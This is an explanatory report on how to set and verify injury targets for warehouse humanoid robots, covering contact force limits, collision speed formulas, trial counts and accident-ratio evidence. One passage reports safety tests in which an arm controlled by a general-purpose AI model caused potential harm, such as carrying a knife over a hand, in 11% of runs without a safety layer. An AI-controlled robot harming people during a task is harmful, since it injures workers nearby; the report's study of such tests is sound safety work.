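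| The detector misses a person | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.8 | At most 2 misses in 10,000 |
| The robot falls while stopping | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4 | At most 1 fall in 10,000 stops |

Making the detector more cautious, so that it stops the robot whenever something might be a person, reduces misses but makes the fall requirement harder to meet. A humanoid can fall on someone each time it stops. If stops near people rose from one every 100 hours to one an hour, meeting the same target would allow a fall in only one stop in a million. Brandt also warns that needless stops annoy workers and tempt them to bypass the safety function.

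Researchers have tried training a second model to predict when the robot is about to lose the ability to stop safely, and to stop it before then. Ding and colleagues think this can reduce the risk, but because the monitor is itself learned, it doesn't supply the missing failure rate.

It seems better for a robot to depend on its balance controller for as little time as possible. A robot that stands beside a packer for ten minutes depends on the controller throughout, while one that kneels in three seconds and then switches off depends on it for a two-hundredth of that time. Kneeling also lets the robot meet the requirement in machinery standards that an emergency stop cut power either at once or after a controlled halt. A robot that stays standing cannot meet it because it has to keep its power on.

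The few seconds of kneeling still have no rating, so the operator has to keep people outside the area the robot could fall into, which extends about 1.6 metres for a humanoid of average height, plus the reach of its arms and whatever it is carrying.

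## Contact force and pressure limits

A detector that misses one packer in 100 is dangerous only if the robot hits the missed packers hard enough to injure them. An engineer can therefore limit how hard the robot may touch someone instead of how often. This suits robots that run on a trained model, because a simpler controller caps the robot's speed and force whatever the model does, so nobody has to prove how often the model makes a mistake.

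### Limits for each part of the body

The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), which covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 10218-2:2025 includes them unchanged in an annex, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026). Under the new edition, only a complete application (the robot with its gripper, load and surroundings) can qualify as collaborative, and a robot alone no longer does.

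DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, commissioned much of the research. The table lists some of the limits from DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017).

| Body region | Force when pressing (N) | Pressure when pressing (N/cm²) | Brief contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110–130 | No limit given |
| Face | 65 | 110 | No limit given |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | Double |
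| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | Double |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | Double |
| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220–250 | Double |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. The pressing limits apply when the robot traps a body part, for example a hand between a tote and a shelf. Contact counts as brief if it lasts under half a second and the person can move away.

Force is the total push, and pressure is the push on each square centimetre. A push of 140 N from a flat, padded forearm spreads over a wide area and causes little pressure. The same push through a tote corner of half a square centimetre produces 280 N/cm², more than twice the limit for the breastbone. The robot has to meet the force limit as well as the pressure limit, because a soft, wide contact can still damage deeper tissue or knock somebody over.

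Zanella and colleagues suggest that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² would allow the robot to move twice as fast. That holds only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the breastbone, the force limit becomes the stricter one at about 1.2 cm².

### The pain experiments

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which each person began to feel pain. DGUV's limits are the third quartile of the results, so about three in four volunteers already felt slight pain at the limit.

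The force limits have a weaker basis. DGUV's research institute reviewed 180 publications and chose values meant to keep injuries below the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The doubling for brief contact also comes from the literature. Later pendulum tests with the Fraunhofer research organisation measured pain and force in actual impacts, and the results should inform the next revision, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. Work on a successor to the 2016 limits began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

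Researchers use pain as a proxy for injury, assuming that pain starts first, because data on mild injuries are scarce. Zanella and colleagues explain that most injury thresholds come from corpses, crash dummies and accident reconstructions, which provide little information about bruises in living people. Park, Han and colleagues relied on the assumption that pain precedes injury when they measured pain in 90 Korean men for *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (2019). The assumption seems reasonable for a blunt push on a healthy adult, but doubtful for someone whose skin tears easily.

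Other studies also used narrow groups. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, tested 40 healthy men. *The influence of contact body size* used 11 men, because the funder asked to exclude sex differences, and turned away applicants with blood-clotting disorders. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* tested impacts on 37 people and found thresholds considerably different from those of earlier studies, which had used different contact conditions.

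### From force to speed

To determine how fast a robot may be moving when it hits someone, ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R and approaches at speed v relative to the person, the body part has mass m_H, and the spring represents soft tissue of stiffness k.

As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same speed. The force peaks at that moment. Because momentum is conserved, the energy stored in the spring is:

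½μv², where μ = (m_R × m_H) ÷ (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass and is always less than the lighter of the two masses. A spring pushing back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k, so the highest permitted speed is:

v = F ÷ √(kμ)

Zanella and colleagues point out that it makes no difference whether the robot then bounces off or stays in contact, because the force has already peaked.

Consider a brief blow to the chest from a robot arm with an effective mass of 10 kg. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the chest's stiffness as 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and its effective mass as 40 kg. The reduced mass is 400 ÷ 50, or 8 kg, and the force limit is 280 N:

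v = 280 ÷ √(25,000 × 8) = 0.63 metres a second

This speed is about half that of a person walking with a tote. At the limit, the chest absorbs 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a 160-gram apple dropped from a metre.

The table applies the formula to other contacts with the same arm. For trapped body parts, it treats the person as an immovable mass, as Zanella and colleagues advise, so μ equals the robot's 10 kg.

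| Contact | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 | 75 | 1.36 |
| Chest, free to move | 280 | 25 | 0.63 |
| Chest, trapped | 140 | 25 | 0.28 |
| Hand, trapped | 140 | 75 | 0.16 |
| Forehead, trapped | 130 | 150 | 0.11 |

Zanella and colleagues say that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for a trapped body part but leaves its mass unchanged. This makes little difference for the chest, but for a hand, which a tote mover is quite likely to trap, the formula would permit 0.68 metres a second, four times the speed in the table.

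### The cost in speed and payload

ISO/TS 15066 estimates a robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, as *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) explains. An arm with 10 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load has an effective mass of 10 kg. Increasing the load to 15 kg raises the effective mass to 20 kg and lowers the permitted speed for a blow to the chest from 0.63 to 0.48 metres a second. Zanella and colleagues report that the estimate is often too cautious, but that in some arm positions the true effective mass is higher.

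A whole humanoid is much heavier than an arm. If a 66 kg robot walks into somebody's chest and its full mass counts, the speed limit is 0.35 metres a second. At 1.2 metres a second, the model gives a force of about 950 N, more than three times the limit for brief contact. If walking takes up half the time needed to move each tote, slowing from 1.2 to 0.35 metres a second would cut the fleet's output by more than half. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot that is switched off also meets the limits.

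Padding as soft as the human chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the robot's permitted speed by about 40%, provided the impact did not compress it completely.

### What the limits leave out

The model uses relative speed, so the person's own movement counts. A packer who walks at 1.6 metres a second into a stationary 10 kg arm hits it at two and a half times the chest limit, and capping the robot's speed cannot prevent that.

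Force and energy limits alone are also inadequate for sharp objects. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain. The pressure limit covers sharp objects in principle, but an engineer has to know what the robot is holding and which edge will strike first. Heat is a separate hazard, as are the chemicals and live wires that OSHA lists among the dangers of robot applications.

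DGUV wants the layout to rule out contact with the head, and says that the eyes and larynx must never be points of contact. An engineer can restrict the space in which a fixed arm moves, but a humanoid that reaches for the lowest shelf moves its hands through the space where a crouching packer's head would be.

**Children and frail people** are not covered by the experiments or the rules. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots, and ISO (2025) appears to exclude places open to the public from the new edition of ISO 10218-2. Even a permitted push can be dangerous to an 85-year-old who cannot step back quickly enough to stay upright.

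The largest hazards that the contact limits omit for the tote-moving fleet are falls and dropped loads. If a 66 kg robot's centre of mass is 0.8 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 500 joules, more than 300 times the energy a chest absorbs at the contact limit. A 10 kg tote that falls one metre releases about 100 joules. The robot's speed hardly affects either figure, so the fleet could meet every contact limit and still cause its seven days-away cases a year from drops.

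DGUV also considers large, angular and heavy workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration, because their inertia normally makes contact exceed the limits. A full tote is large, angular and heavy.

Checking compliance is also harder for robots that use learned policies. In DGUV's method, a tester fixes a force sensor with a spring at the places where a collision could happen and lets the robot hit it. If the robot's paths are well planned, a few contact scenarios may be enough. A robot using a learned policy doesn't repeat its paths, so the tester has to assume the highest speed and worst posture that the controller allows. The test results remain valid after a software update only if the update doesn't change that controller.

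### Humanoids and the Figure lawsuit

Humanoid makers advertise features that reduce contact forces. Mondaq describes foam-padded limbs on the Figure 03 and touch sensors in its hands that detect forces as small as three grams. Such sensors help more when a robot traps a worker than when it strikes one, because a strike leaves the robot very little time to react. In the chest example, the force peaks about 28 milliseconds after first contact.

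Figure's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in 2025. According to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, he says Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. According to TecnoAndroid's *Ex capo sicurezza accusa Figure AI*, the complaint alleges that the robots' force and speed exceeded levels considered safe for contact with people. Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court.

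Neither article gives a measured force or speed, so the claim can't be compared with the limits. Many factory robots could also fracture a skull, and employers accept this because a fence keeps people away. The safety of a robot meant for homes depends mainly on whether a reliable controller keeps it from using its full strength near people. If the account is accurate, the gash suggests that nothing limited the robot's strength on that occasion.

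### Combining a contact limit with a target

Brandt separates a safety function's sensitivity (how much force it takes to stop the robot) from its reliability (how rarely it fails). Videos of robots stopping when they touch a balloon show only sensitivity. A contact limit needs both. The limit moves most collisions into a lower severity class, and a statistical target then covers cases where the limit fails or doesn't apply.

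In the earlier example, the operator accepts 1.6 days-away cases a year, but a detector that misses one person in 100 leaves 40.

Suppose every robot always moves slowly enough to meet the contact limits. The same detector still leaves 40 collisions a year, but most cause pain at worst. If one in 1,000 puts somebody off work, for instance because the person falls backwards, collisions cause on average one days-away case every 25 years. The one in 1,000 is a guess that the operator would have to check against records of actual collisions.

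The speed limiter can fail too. DGUV requires such functions to meet performance level d, which allows up to 4 dangerous failures a year across the fleet. A robot with a broken limiter but a working detector would seriously injure somebody about once in 100,000 hours. With a yearly inspection, a fault lasts 2,000 running hours on average, so about one failure in 50 leads to an injury. At 4 failures a year, that adds about 0.08 cases a year.

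Painful collisions need their own limit, because the operator could otherwise meet the days-away target with a detector that missed four people in ten, and the 500 workers would suffer 1,600 painful collisions a year. A limit of 50 a year, or one per worker every ten years, would require the detector to miss no more than one person in 80.

Operators will be tempted to slow the robots only when somebody is near. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, ran a fixed two-armed robot this way on an electric-motor production line. A neural network detected people in the area, and the robot slowed to speeds consistent with the contact limits when somebody entered an outer zone and stopped if they came closer. The robot ran without a fence for just over five hours and made 108 motors, but that is far too short a run to estimate an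 injury rate. One of its arms held a soldering iron, which can burn someone at any speed.

With this arrangement, if the detector misses someone, the robot hits them at full speed and the contact limit does not protect them. The tote-moving fleet would return to 40 injuries a year. A permanent speed cap avoids this. A reasonable compromise is to lift the cap only in aisles that a light curtain or locked gate keeps empty.

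With the permanent cap, collisions and limiter faults together account for about 0.12 of the 1.6 days-away cases budgeted per year, and drops account for 0.07 after the rerouting. That leaves about 1.4 cases a year for falls, so the robot could fall in one of every 2,900 emergency stops, instead of the one in 10,000 the earlier budget allowed.

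## How many trials a target requires

An engineer who wants to show that a robot falls in at most one of every 2,900 emergency stops needs about 8,700 stops in a row without a fall, or three times 2,900. The same factor of three applies to almost any rare event, including injuries per robot-hour.

### The rule of three

Suppose injuries happen one at a time, independently of each other, and at a steady average rate of λ per hour. The number of injuries in T hours then follows a Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of exactly k injuries:

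P(k) = (λT)ᵏ × e^(−λT) ÷ k!

For no injuries at all, this simplifies to e^(−λT). At the human rate of 4 days-away cases per million hours, a fleet would have one case every 250,000 hours on average, but it would still get through any particular 250,000 hours without a case 37% of the time. A clean record of that length is therefore weak evidence. The probability falls to 5% when

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

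If nobody gets hurt in T hours, the operator can use the rule of three to claim with 95% confidence that the injury rate is below 3/T per hour. The table applies this rule to the average injury rates of American workers.

| Harm | Human rate per million hours | Hours needed without a case | Time for the fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable case | 11.5 | 260,000 | 24 days |
| Days-away case | 4 | 750,000 | 68 days |
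| Death | 0.0165 | 180 million | 45 years |

The stricter harm-to-others limit of 0.2 days-away cases per million hours requires 15 million hours without a case, which would take the fleet nearly four years. The railway rule MEM, at 1.25 deaths per billion robot-hours, would require 600 years without a death. All these times assume that the robots fail independently. With the correlation of 0.01 in the shared-fault example, the 68 days would become about two years.

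The 95% is the confidence level of the test, so a robot exactly at the limit still passes one test in 20 by luck. Betschinske and colleagues stress that passing does not establish how good a system is. They also note that ISO 21448, the car standard, prescribes no confidence level and uses 67% in its worked example. The factor of three falls to 1.1 at 67% confidence, where a system exactly at the limit passes one test in three, and rises to 4.6 at 99%.

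### Allowing for some injuries

Requiring zero days-away cases in a trial fails many robots that are safe enough. A fleet that injures people at half the human rate would average 1.5 such cases in 750,000 hours, so it has only a 22% chance of having none. That 22% is the test's power for this fleet, meaning the probability that a good enough system passes.

A longer test that allows a few cases has more power. The engineer decides how many cases to allow, then makes the test long enough that a robot with the human injury rate would have a 5% chance of staying within that number.

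| Days-away cases allowed | Hours of testing | Chance that a robot twice as safe as people passes | Chance that a robot ten times as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 1.2 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 1.6 million | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 2.6 million | 57% | Over 99% |
| 12 | 4.9 million | 82% | Over 99% |

Researchers often aim for a power of 80%. At that power, a trial of a robot twice as safe as people takes 4.9 million hours, or about 15 months for the fleet. A trial of a robot ten times as safe takes less than four months, because larger differences are easier to detect.

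The table covers only the claim that the robot is safer than people. Showing that it is at least twice or ten times as safe means testing against a half or a tenth of the human rate, which takes two or ten times as many hours. To have a good chance of passing, the robot also has to be safer than claimed. In the two columns for 80% power, it is twice as safe as claimed, so in the last row it is 20 times as safe as people.

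| Claim | Days-away cases, clean record | Days-away cases, 80% power | Deaths, clean record | Deaths, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than people | 68 days | 15 months | 45 years | 295 years |
| At least twice as safe | 4½ months | 2½ years | 91 years | 590 years |
| At least ten times as safe | 2 years | 12 years | 450 years | 2,900 years |

The tote-moving fleet causes about 7 days-away cases a year by dropping totes, while the workers it replaced had 16. People working the same hours would have 7 or fewer cases in only one year out of 100. One year's record is therefore enough to show that the fleet injures people less often than the workers were injured, but far too little to draw any conclusion about deaths.

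Before testing starts, the operator has to fix the length of the test and the number of cases allowed. If the operator starts with a test that allows no cases, then extends it after the first case and again after the second, a robot exactly at the limit has a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Why weighting raises the need

The weighted score described earlier counts a minor case as 1, a days-away case as 10 and a death as 1,000. Estimating this score takes far more hours of operation than estimating a simple injury rate, because a single death changes it so much.

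For a Poisson count, the variance equals the average. Multiplying a count by a weight w multiplies its variance by w². If the classes of harm occur independently, the score after T hours has:

average = T × (w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃)

variance = T × (w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + w₃²λ₃)

At the human rates, the classes contribute as follows:

| Harm | Rate per hour | Weight | Share of the score | Weight² × rate | Share of the variance |
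|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable case without days away | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 12% | 0.0000075 | 0.04% |
| Days-away case | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 62% | 0.0004 | 2.4% |
| Death | 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 26% | 0.0165 | 97.6% |

Deaths make up a quarter of the score and nearly all of its uncertainty. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the variance. For a standard error of 25% of the score, the hours required are:

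T = 0.0169 ÷ (0.25² × (6.4 × 10⁻⁵)²) = 66 million

An unweighted count reaches the same precision after 16 cases, which would take the fleet 1.4 million hours, or four months. The weighted score would take more than 16 years, and after one year its standard error would be as large as the score itself.

Even 66 million hours would include only about one death on average. One time in three there would be none, and the score would come out about a quarter too low. The hours required depend heavily on the weight given to a death. With a weight of 100, the fleet needs 3.8 million hours, and with 10,000 it needs 580 million, or 146 years.

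Leaving deaths out of the score cuts the requirement to 2.9 million hours, or about nine months. An operator could publish a weighted injury score every year, but it cannot tell from death counts whether the fleet also meets a separate limit on deaths.

### What robot tests have shown so far

Published safety tests of learned robots use far fewer trials. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models on tasks with a deliberate hazard, such as moving a cup of water past a laptop. They ran 92 simulated tasks three times each and 13 tasks once each on a real arm. They counted potential harm as harm, such as the arm carrying a knife over somebody's hand.

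Without a safety layer, an arm controlled by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11% of simulated runs. With one, in which a second model reviews the task, each action and steps such as opening the gripper, the arm caused no harm in 276 simulated runs or in 13 real ones.

By the rule of three, the true harm rate could be as high as about 1% per simulated run. Because the three runs of each task resemble each other, the simulated evidence may be closer to 92 independent trials, which would raise the limit to about 3%. The rule is too rough for 13 runs, where the exact calculation, (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, gives a limit of 21%. The clean record on the real arm also includes two tasks that the arm never completed, moving a cleaver around a hand and handing over a small knife.

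The test does show that the safety layer helps, since chance cannot plausibly explain a drop from 31 harmful runs to none. Small tests are often enough to compare two systems, but showing that a rate is very low takes many more trials.

These rates also don't translate directly into harm per hour, because the researchers chose hazardous tasks. If a warehouse robot met one comparable hazard every 1,000 hours and caused actual or potential harm in 1% of those encounters, it would do so 10 times per million hours. That is two and a half times the human rate of days-away cases, although many of the robot's cases would injure nobody.

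*RoboShackles* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 1,200 computer-generated hazardous scenes. Extra training cut the share of scenes in which one robot model proposed an unsafe action from 98.92% to 9.67%. With 1,200 scenes, the second figure is accurate to within about two percentage points. However, the test counted any movement as unsafe, so a model that always stood still would have scored perfectly. The test also provides no hours of exposure.

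### Lessons from driving

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. An earlier calculation by Smith, reported in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020), used 99% confidence. It gave 725,000 miles for crashes of all kinds and 300 million, about 400 times as many, for fatal ones.

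Proving an improvement takes even longer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives RAND's figure for showing a 20% lower death rate as about 5 billion miles. Cars meeting that standard would still have about 43 deaths over that distance. A car that really was 20% safer would fail this test at least half the time, and giving it an 80% chance of passing takes more than 11 billion miles.

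Some calculated test requirements are weaker than they appear. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes one death per million hours of human driving at 30 miles an hour, and concludes that a car needs 30 million miles to show that it matches people. But a car as dangerous as a human driver has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a death. The rule of three would require 90 million miles without a death.

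Waymo's robotaxis have since driven enough to compare these calculations with a real record. The severity of the harm that their data can measure has risen with the mileage:

| Miles | Published result |
|---|---|
| 6.1 million, with trained operators on board | Enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two mildest severity classes |
| 7.1 million, driverless | 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers |
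| 25.3 million, driverless | 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury |
| 56.7 million, driverless | Crashes compared separately for 11 crash types |
| 271.3 million, driverless | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

The first row comes from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the comparisons at 7.1 and 56.7 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the insurance study. The last row is Waymo's own figure for the period up to June 2026. Waymo had about three crashes with serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

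Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still does not have enough miles to examine deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even if no Waymo crash had killed anyone, its mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it matches human drivers. At its current pace of over 4 million miles a week, Waymo would need more than 20 years to reach 5 billion.

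Waymo's results by city illustrate the rule of three. Its cars had no crashes with serious injury or death in Atlanta, Austin or Los Angeles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9, 3.6 and 10 such crashes over the same miles. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none in Atlanta, 3% in Austin and less than one in 20,000 in Los Angeles. Only the Austin and Los Angeles records are therefore good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers.

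Small samples can also make a safe fleet look dangerous. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars crashed far less often than human drivers overall but 4% more often in Austin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety cautioned that it had relatively little data from Austin.

The human record also needs to be large, up to a point. Waymo calculates that the uncertainty in one of its comparisons barely changes once the human drivers have covered more than 100 million miles. The American injury survey covers about 214 billion hours, so chance has little effect on its injury rates. Chance does matter when an operator builds a baseline from its own sites. If its workers had 16 days-away cases in 4 million hours, and its robots then had 7 in the same number of hours, a difference at least that favourable to the robots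 would arise 4.7% of the time even if the true rates were equal. If the human rate were known precisely to be 4 per million hours, the figure would be 1%.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A sequential test lets the engineer look at the results continuously and stop early. The best-known version, developed by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares how well two rates explain the record so far. Take the human rate of 4 days-away cases per million hours and a robot with half that rate. With a 5% risk of passing a robot at the human rate and a 20% risk of failing the safer one, the rules are:

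- The robot passes once its hours reach 1.39 million plus 347,000 for each case so far.
- The robot fails if its hours are no more than 347,000 for each case so far, minus 780,000.
- Otherwise, the test continues.

A third case within the first 260,000 hours would end the test. The test takes an average of about 3.1 million hours for a robot at half the human rate, compared with 4.9 million for the fixed test. For a robot at the full human rate, it takes about 1.7 million hours, so the robot injures about 7 people instead of the 19 it would injure during the fixed test.

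However, the earliest possible pass comes later, at 1.39 million hours compared with 750,000 for the clean-record test. Betschinske and colleagues reach the same conclusion for cars, and see the option to stop at any time as the main benefit. They also warn about one published proposal, which compared a barely acceptable system with a worse one. That test can finish sooner, but it no longer limits the chance that an unacceptable system passes to the usual 5%.

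### Using what is already known

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a description of how likely each possible injury rate seems before testing, and updates it with the results. An engineer who treats every rate as equally likely gets exactly the rule of three. Another common choice, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero and lowers the factor from 3 to 1.9. This cuts the required testing by over a third without any new evidence about the robot, so Betschinske and colleagues recommend treating all rates as equally likely until engineers agree on how to justify a different prior.

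Evidence from earlier use can justify a larger reduction in test hours. Suppose an earlier robot model ran for 2 million hours without a days-away case, and the target is one case per million hours. If the new model is equally safe, it needs only 1 million more hours without a case, instead of 3 million. If a regulator counts each of the old hours as half an hour, it needs 2 million. There is no standard way to set that discount, and even a small software change can alter a robot's behaviour a lot.

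A favourable prior can also reduce the testing required when no failures occur but increase it after failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* uses a cautious Bayesian method that requires only a partial prior. With no deaths, the method needs 69 million miles instead of 275 million to show that a car matches the human death rate. After 43 deaths, it needs 10 to 20 times more miles than the other methods to show a death rate 20% below the human rate.

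### Simulation

A simulator can run for millions of hours without hurting anyone, and it can quickly expose a bad system. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the planning software of Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The simulated car crashed once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate. But the simulator gave the software the exact position of everything around the car, so the test could not include crashes that start with a failure to detect a pedestrian.

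Good simulation results are less convincing than bad ones, because a simulator contains only the hazards someone put into it. Koopman and Wagner imagine a programme of 10 billion simulated miles built on 100 million miles of recorded driving. Many events that happen on average once in 100 million miles would be missing from the recordings, and therefore from the simulation.

If a warehouse operator built its simulator from a million hours of recordings, a hazard that occurs on average once in a million hours would have a 37% chance of being absent. If there were 100 such hazards, about 37 would be missing. Together, the missing hazards would occur about once every 27,000 hours, so the fleet would meet one every two or three days. Running the simulator for longer would not reveal them.

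Replaying recordings from real robots is more reliable for some parts of the system. An engineer can run a new version of the person detector on old camera footage and count the people it misses, provided the cameras have not changed. Replay does not work for balance or grip, because a robot that moves differently changes what happens next, and the recording no longer applies.

### Staged tests of the dangerous moments

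Waiting for dangerous situations to arise wastes most of the testing time. In the earlier safety budget without a speed cap, the detector could miss at most 2 people in 10,000. Showing this would require 15,000 approaches without a miss. At one dangerous approach every 100 hours, that would take 1.5 million hours of normal work. If testers staged an approach every minute, for instance with a moving dummy, the same test would take 250 hours.

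To turn the result into an injury rate, the operator also has to measure how often dangerous approaches happen in normal work. Betschinske and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 allows engineers to estimate the two quantities separately and add their error probabilities. Estimating each with 97.5% confidence therefore gives at least 95% confidence in the combined result, but it raises the number of staged approaches from 15,000 to about 18,000.

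The weak point is that the staged approaches may not resemble real ones. A dummy on a rail does not crouch behind a pallet or reach around the robot for a dropped label. If crouching people account for one approach in 50 and the detector misses 1% of them, those misses alone use up the allowance of 2 in 10,000. A test without crouching people would not reveal this.

Testing in the most dangerous parts of the warehouse is a milder version of the same idea. Suppose narrow aisles at shift change take up 2% of the robots' hours but produce 60% of their dangerous approaches. Testing only there would produce dangerous approaches at 30 times the average rate, so the engineer could divide the measured rate by 30 to estimate the average. But if those conditions actually produced 40% of dangerous approaches, the estimate would be a third too low. Betschinske and colleagues found no published road test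 that calculated how many fewer miles it needed because its routes were difficult.

In theory, testing a system's parts separately can save even more trials if the parts fail independently. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the tolerable rate of fatal accidents for its perception tests at between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human rate, which makes direct testing impractical. If two detectors each missed one person in 100 and their misses were independent, they would both miss one person in 10,000. An engineer would need only about 300 trials of each detector without a miss, instead of 30,000 of the pair. However, two cameras in the same aisle are unlikely to fail independently.

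### Evidence that arrives after release

A maker cannot collect most of this evidence before selling robots. With 50 test robots each running 4,000 hours a year, showing that they match human rates would take 16 months without a recordable case, nearly four years without a days-away case and 900 years without a death. Koopman and Wagner call the problem circular because large-scale use is hard to justify until the uncertainty falls, and only large-scale use can reduce it.

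Software updates make a target harder to verify. If the fleet of 1,000 gets a new version every week, it runs each version for a total of about 77,000 hours. A week without injuries shows only that the rate is below 39 per million hours, almost ten times the human rate of days-away cases. To show a lower rate, the operator has to combine the records of many versions, which assumes that no update made the robots more dangerous.

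Staged tests are short enough to repeat for every version. Ten robots that each make an emergency stop every two minutes complete the 8,700 stops in 29 hours. The operator could require a test with no failures before each release and use the combined injury record to check whether the staged tests still predict what happens in the aisles.

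## Minor incidents as evidence about severe harm

The tote-moving fleet would have to run for 45 years without a death to show that it kills people no more often than human workers die on the job. It would drop 40,000 totes in its first year. If small events like these reliably predicted severe ones, an operator could estimate the death rate within months. Safety engineers use the term "precursor" for a minor or harmless event that signals a severe one, and safety managers have relied on the idea since the 1930s.

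### The accident triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published the best-known ratio of minor to severe accidents in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Managers drew the 300:29:1 ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many came to believe that cutting minor accidents would cut severe ones in proportion.

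Frank Bird later repeated the analysis at another insurer with far more data. According to Professional Safety (2007), his study covered 1,753,498 accidents at 297 companies, whose employees worked more than 3 billion hours. For each major injury, Bird counted 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 incidents that caused neither injury nor damage. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) lists a third ratio, from 50 plants of one multinational company, of 19 minor injuries and 175 accidents without injury for each major injury.

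Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his records are lost. For *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) asked about them with someone who had co-written a later edition of Heinrich's book, but who had worked only from the earlier editions. Even the size of the sample is unclear. Heinrich first mentioned "over 5,000 cases" in his fourth edition, 28 years after the first, while Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, put the total at about 50,000. Heinrich also changed his description of the 330 accidents without explanation. In the first edition they all had the same cause, and by the third they had all happened to the same person.

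That last version leads to absurd results. Manuele points out that, by Heinrich's ratio, a builder who steps backwards through an unguarded opening on the tenth floor has ten chances in eleven of being unhurt. Heinrich's "major" injuries also included any case that an employer reported to its insurer. A cut that needed stitches could count the same as a broken neck, so even an accurate ratio would not help estimate deaths.

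The ratio also varies between industries. Rebbitt gives these British figures:

| Industry | Reportable injuries | Other injuries | Accidents without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food manufacture | 1 | 5 | 48 |
| Oil production | 1 | 4 | 126 |
| Hospital | 1 | 10 | 195 |
| Construction | 1 | 56 | 3,569 |

An engineer who used the food industry's ratio of reportable injuries to harmless accidents to estimate injuries on a building site would overestimate them by a factor of 74. Some of the difference may come from how carefully each industry records harmless accidents, but a robot maker who borrowed another industry's ratio would have the same problem.

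### American injuries and deaths since 2016

Minor injuries in the United States have fallen over the past decade without a matching fall in the death rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.86 million recordable cases in private industry in 2016 and 2.41 million in 2025, a 16% drop. The death rate stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 per 100,000 full-time equivalent workers from 2015 to 2024, according to the bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026).

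A fairer comparison leaves out illnesses and uses the same years for both counts. From 2016 to 2024, injuries fell by 14%, while deaths fell by 2%, from 5,190 to 5,070. If deaths had also fallen by 14%, there would have been about 4,470 in 2024. Random variation in a count of that size is typically no more than about 140 either way, so it cannot explain the gap of 600.

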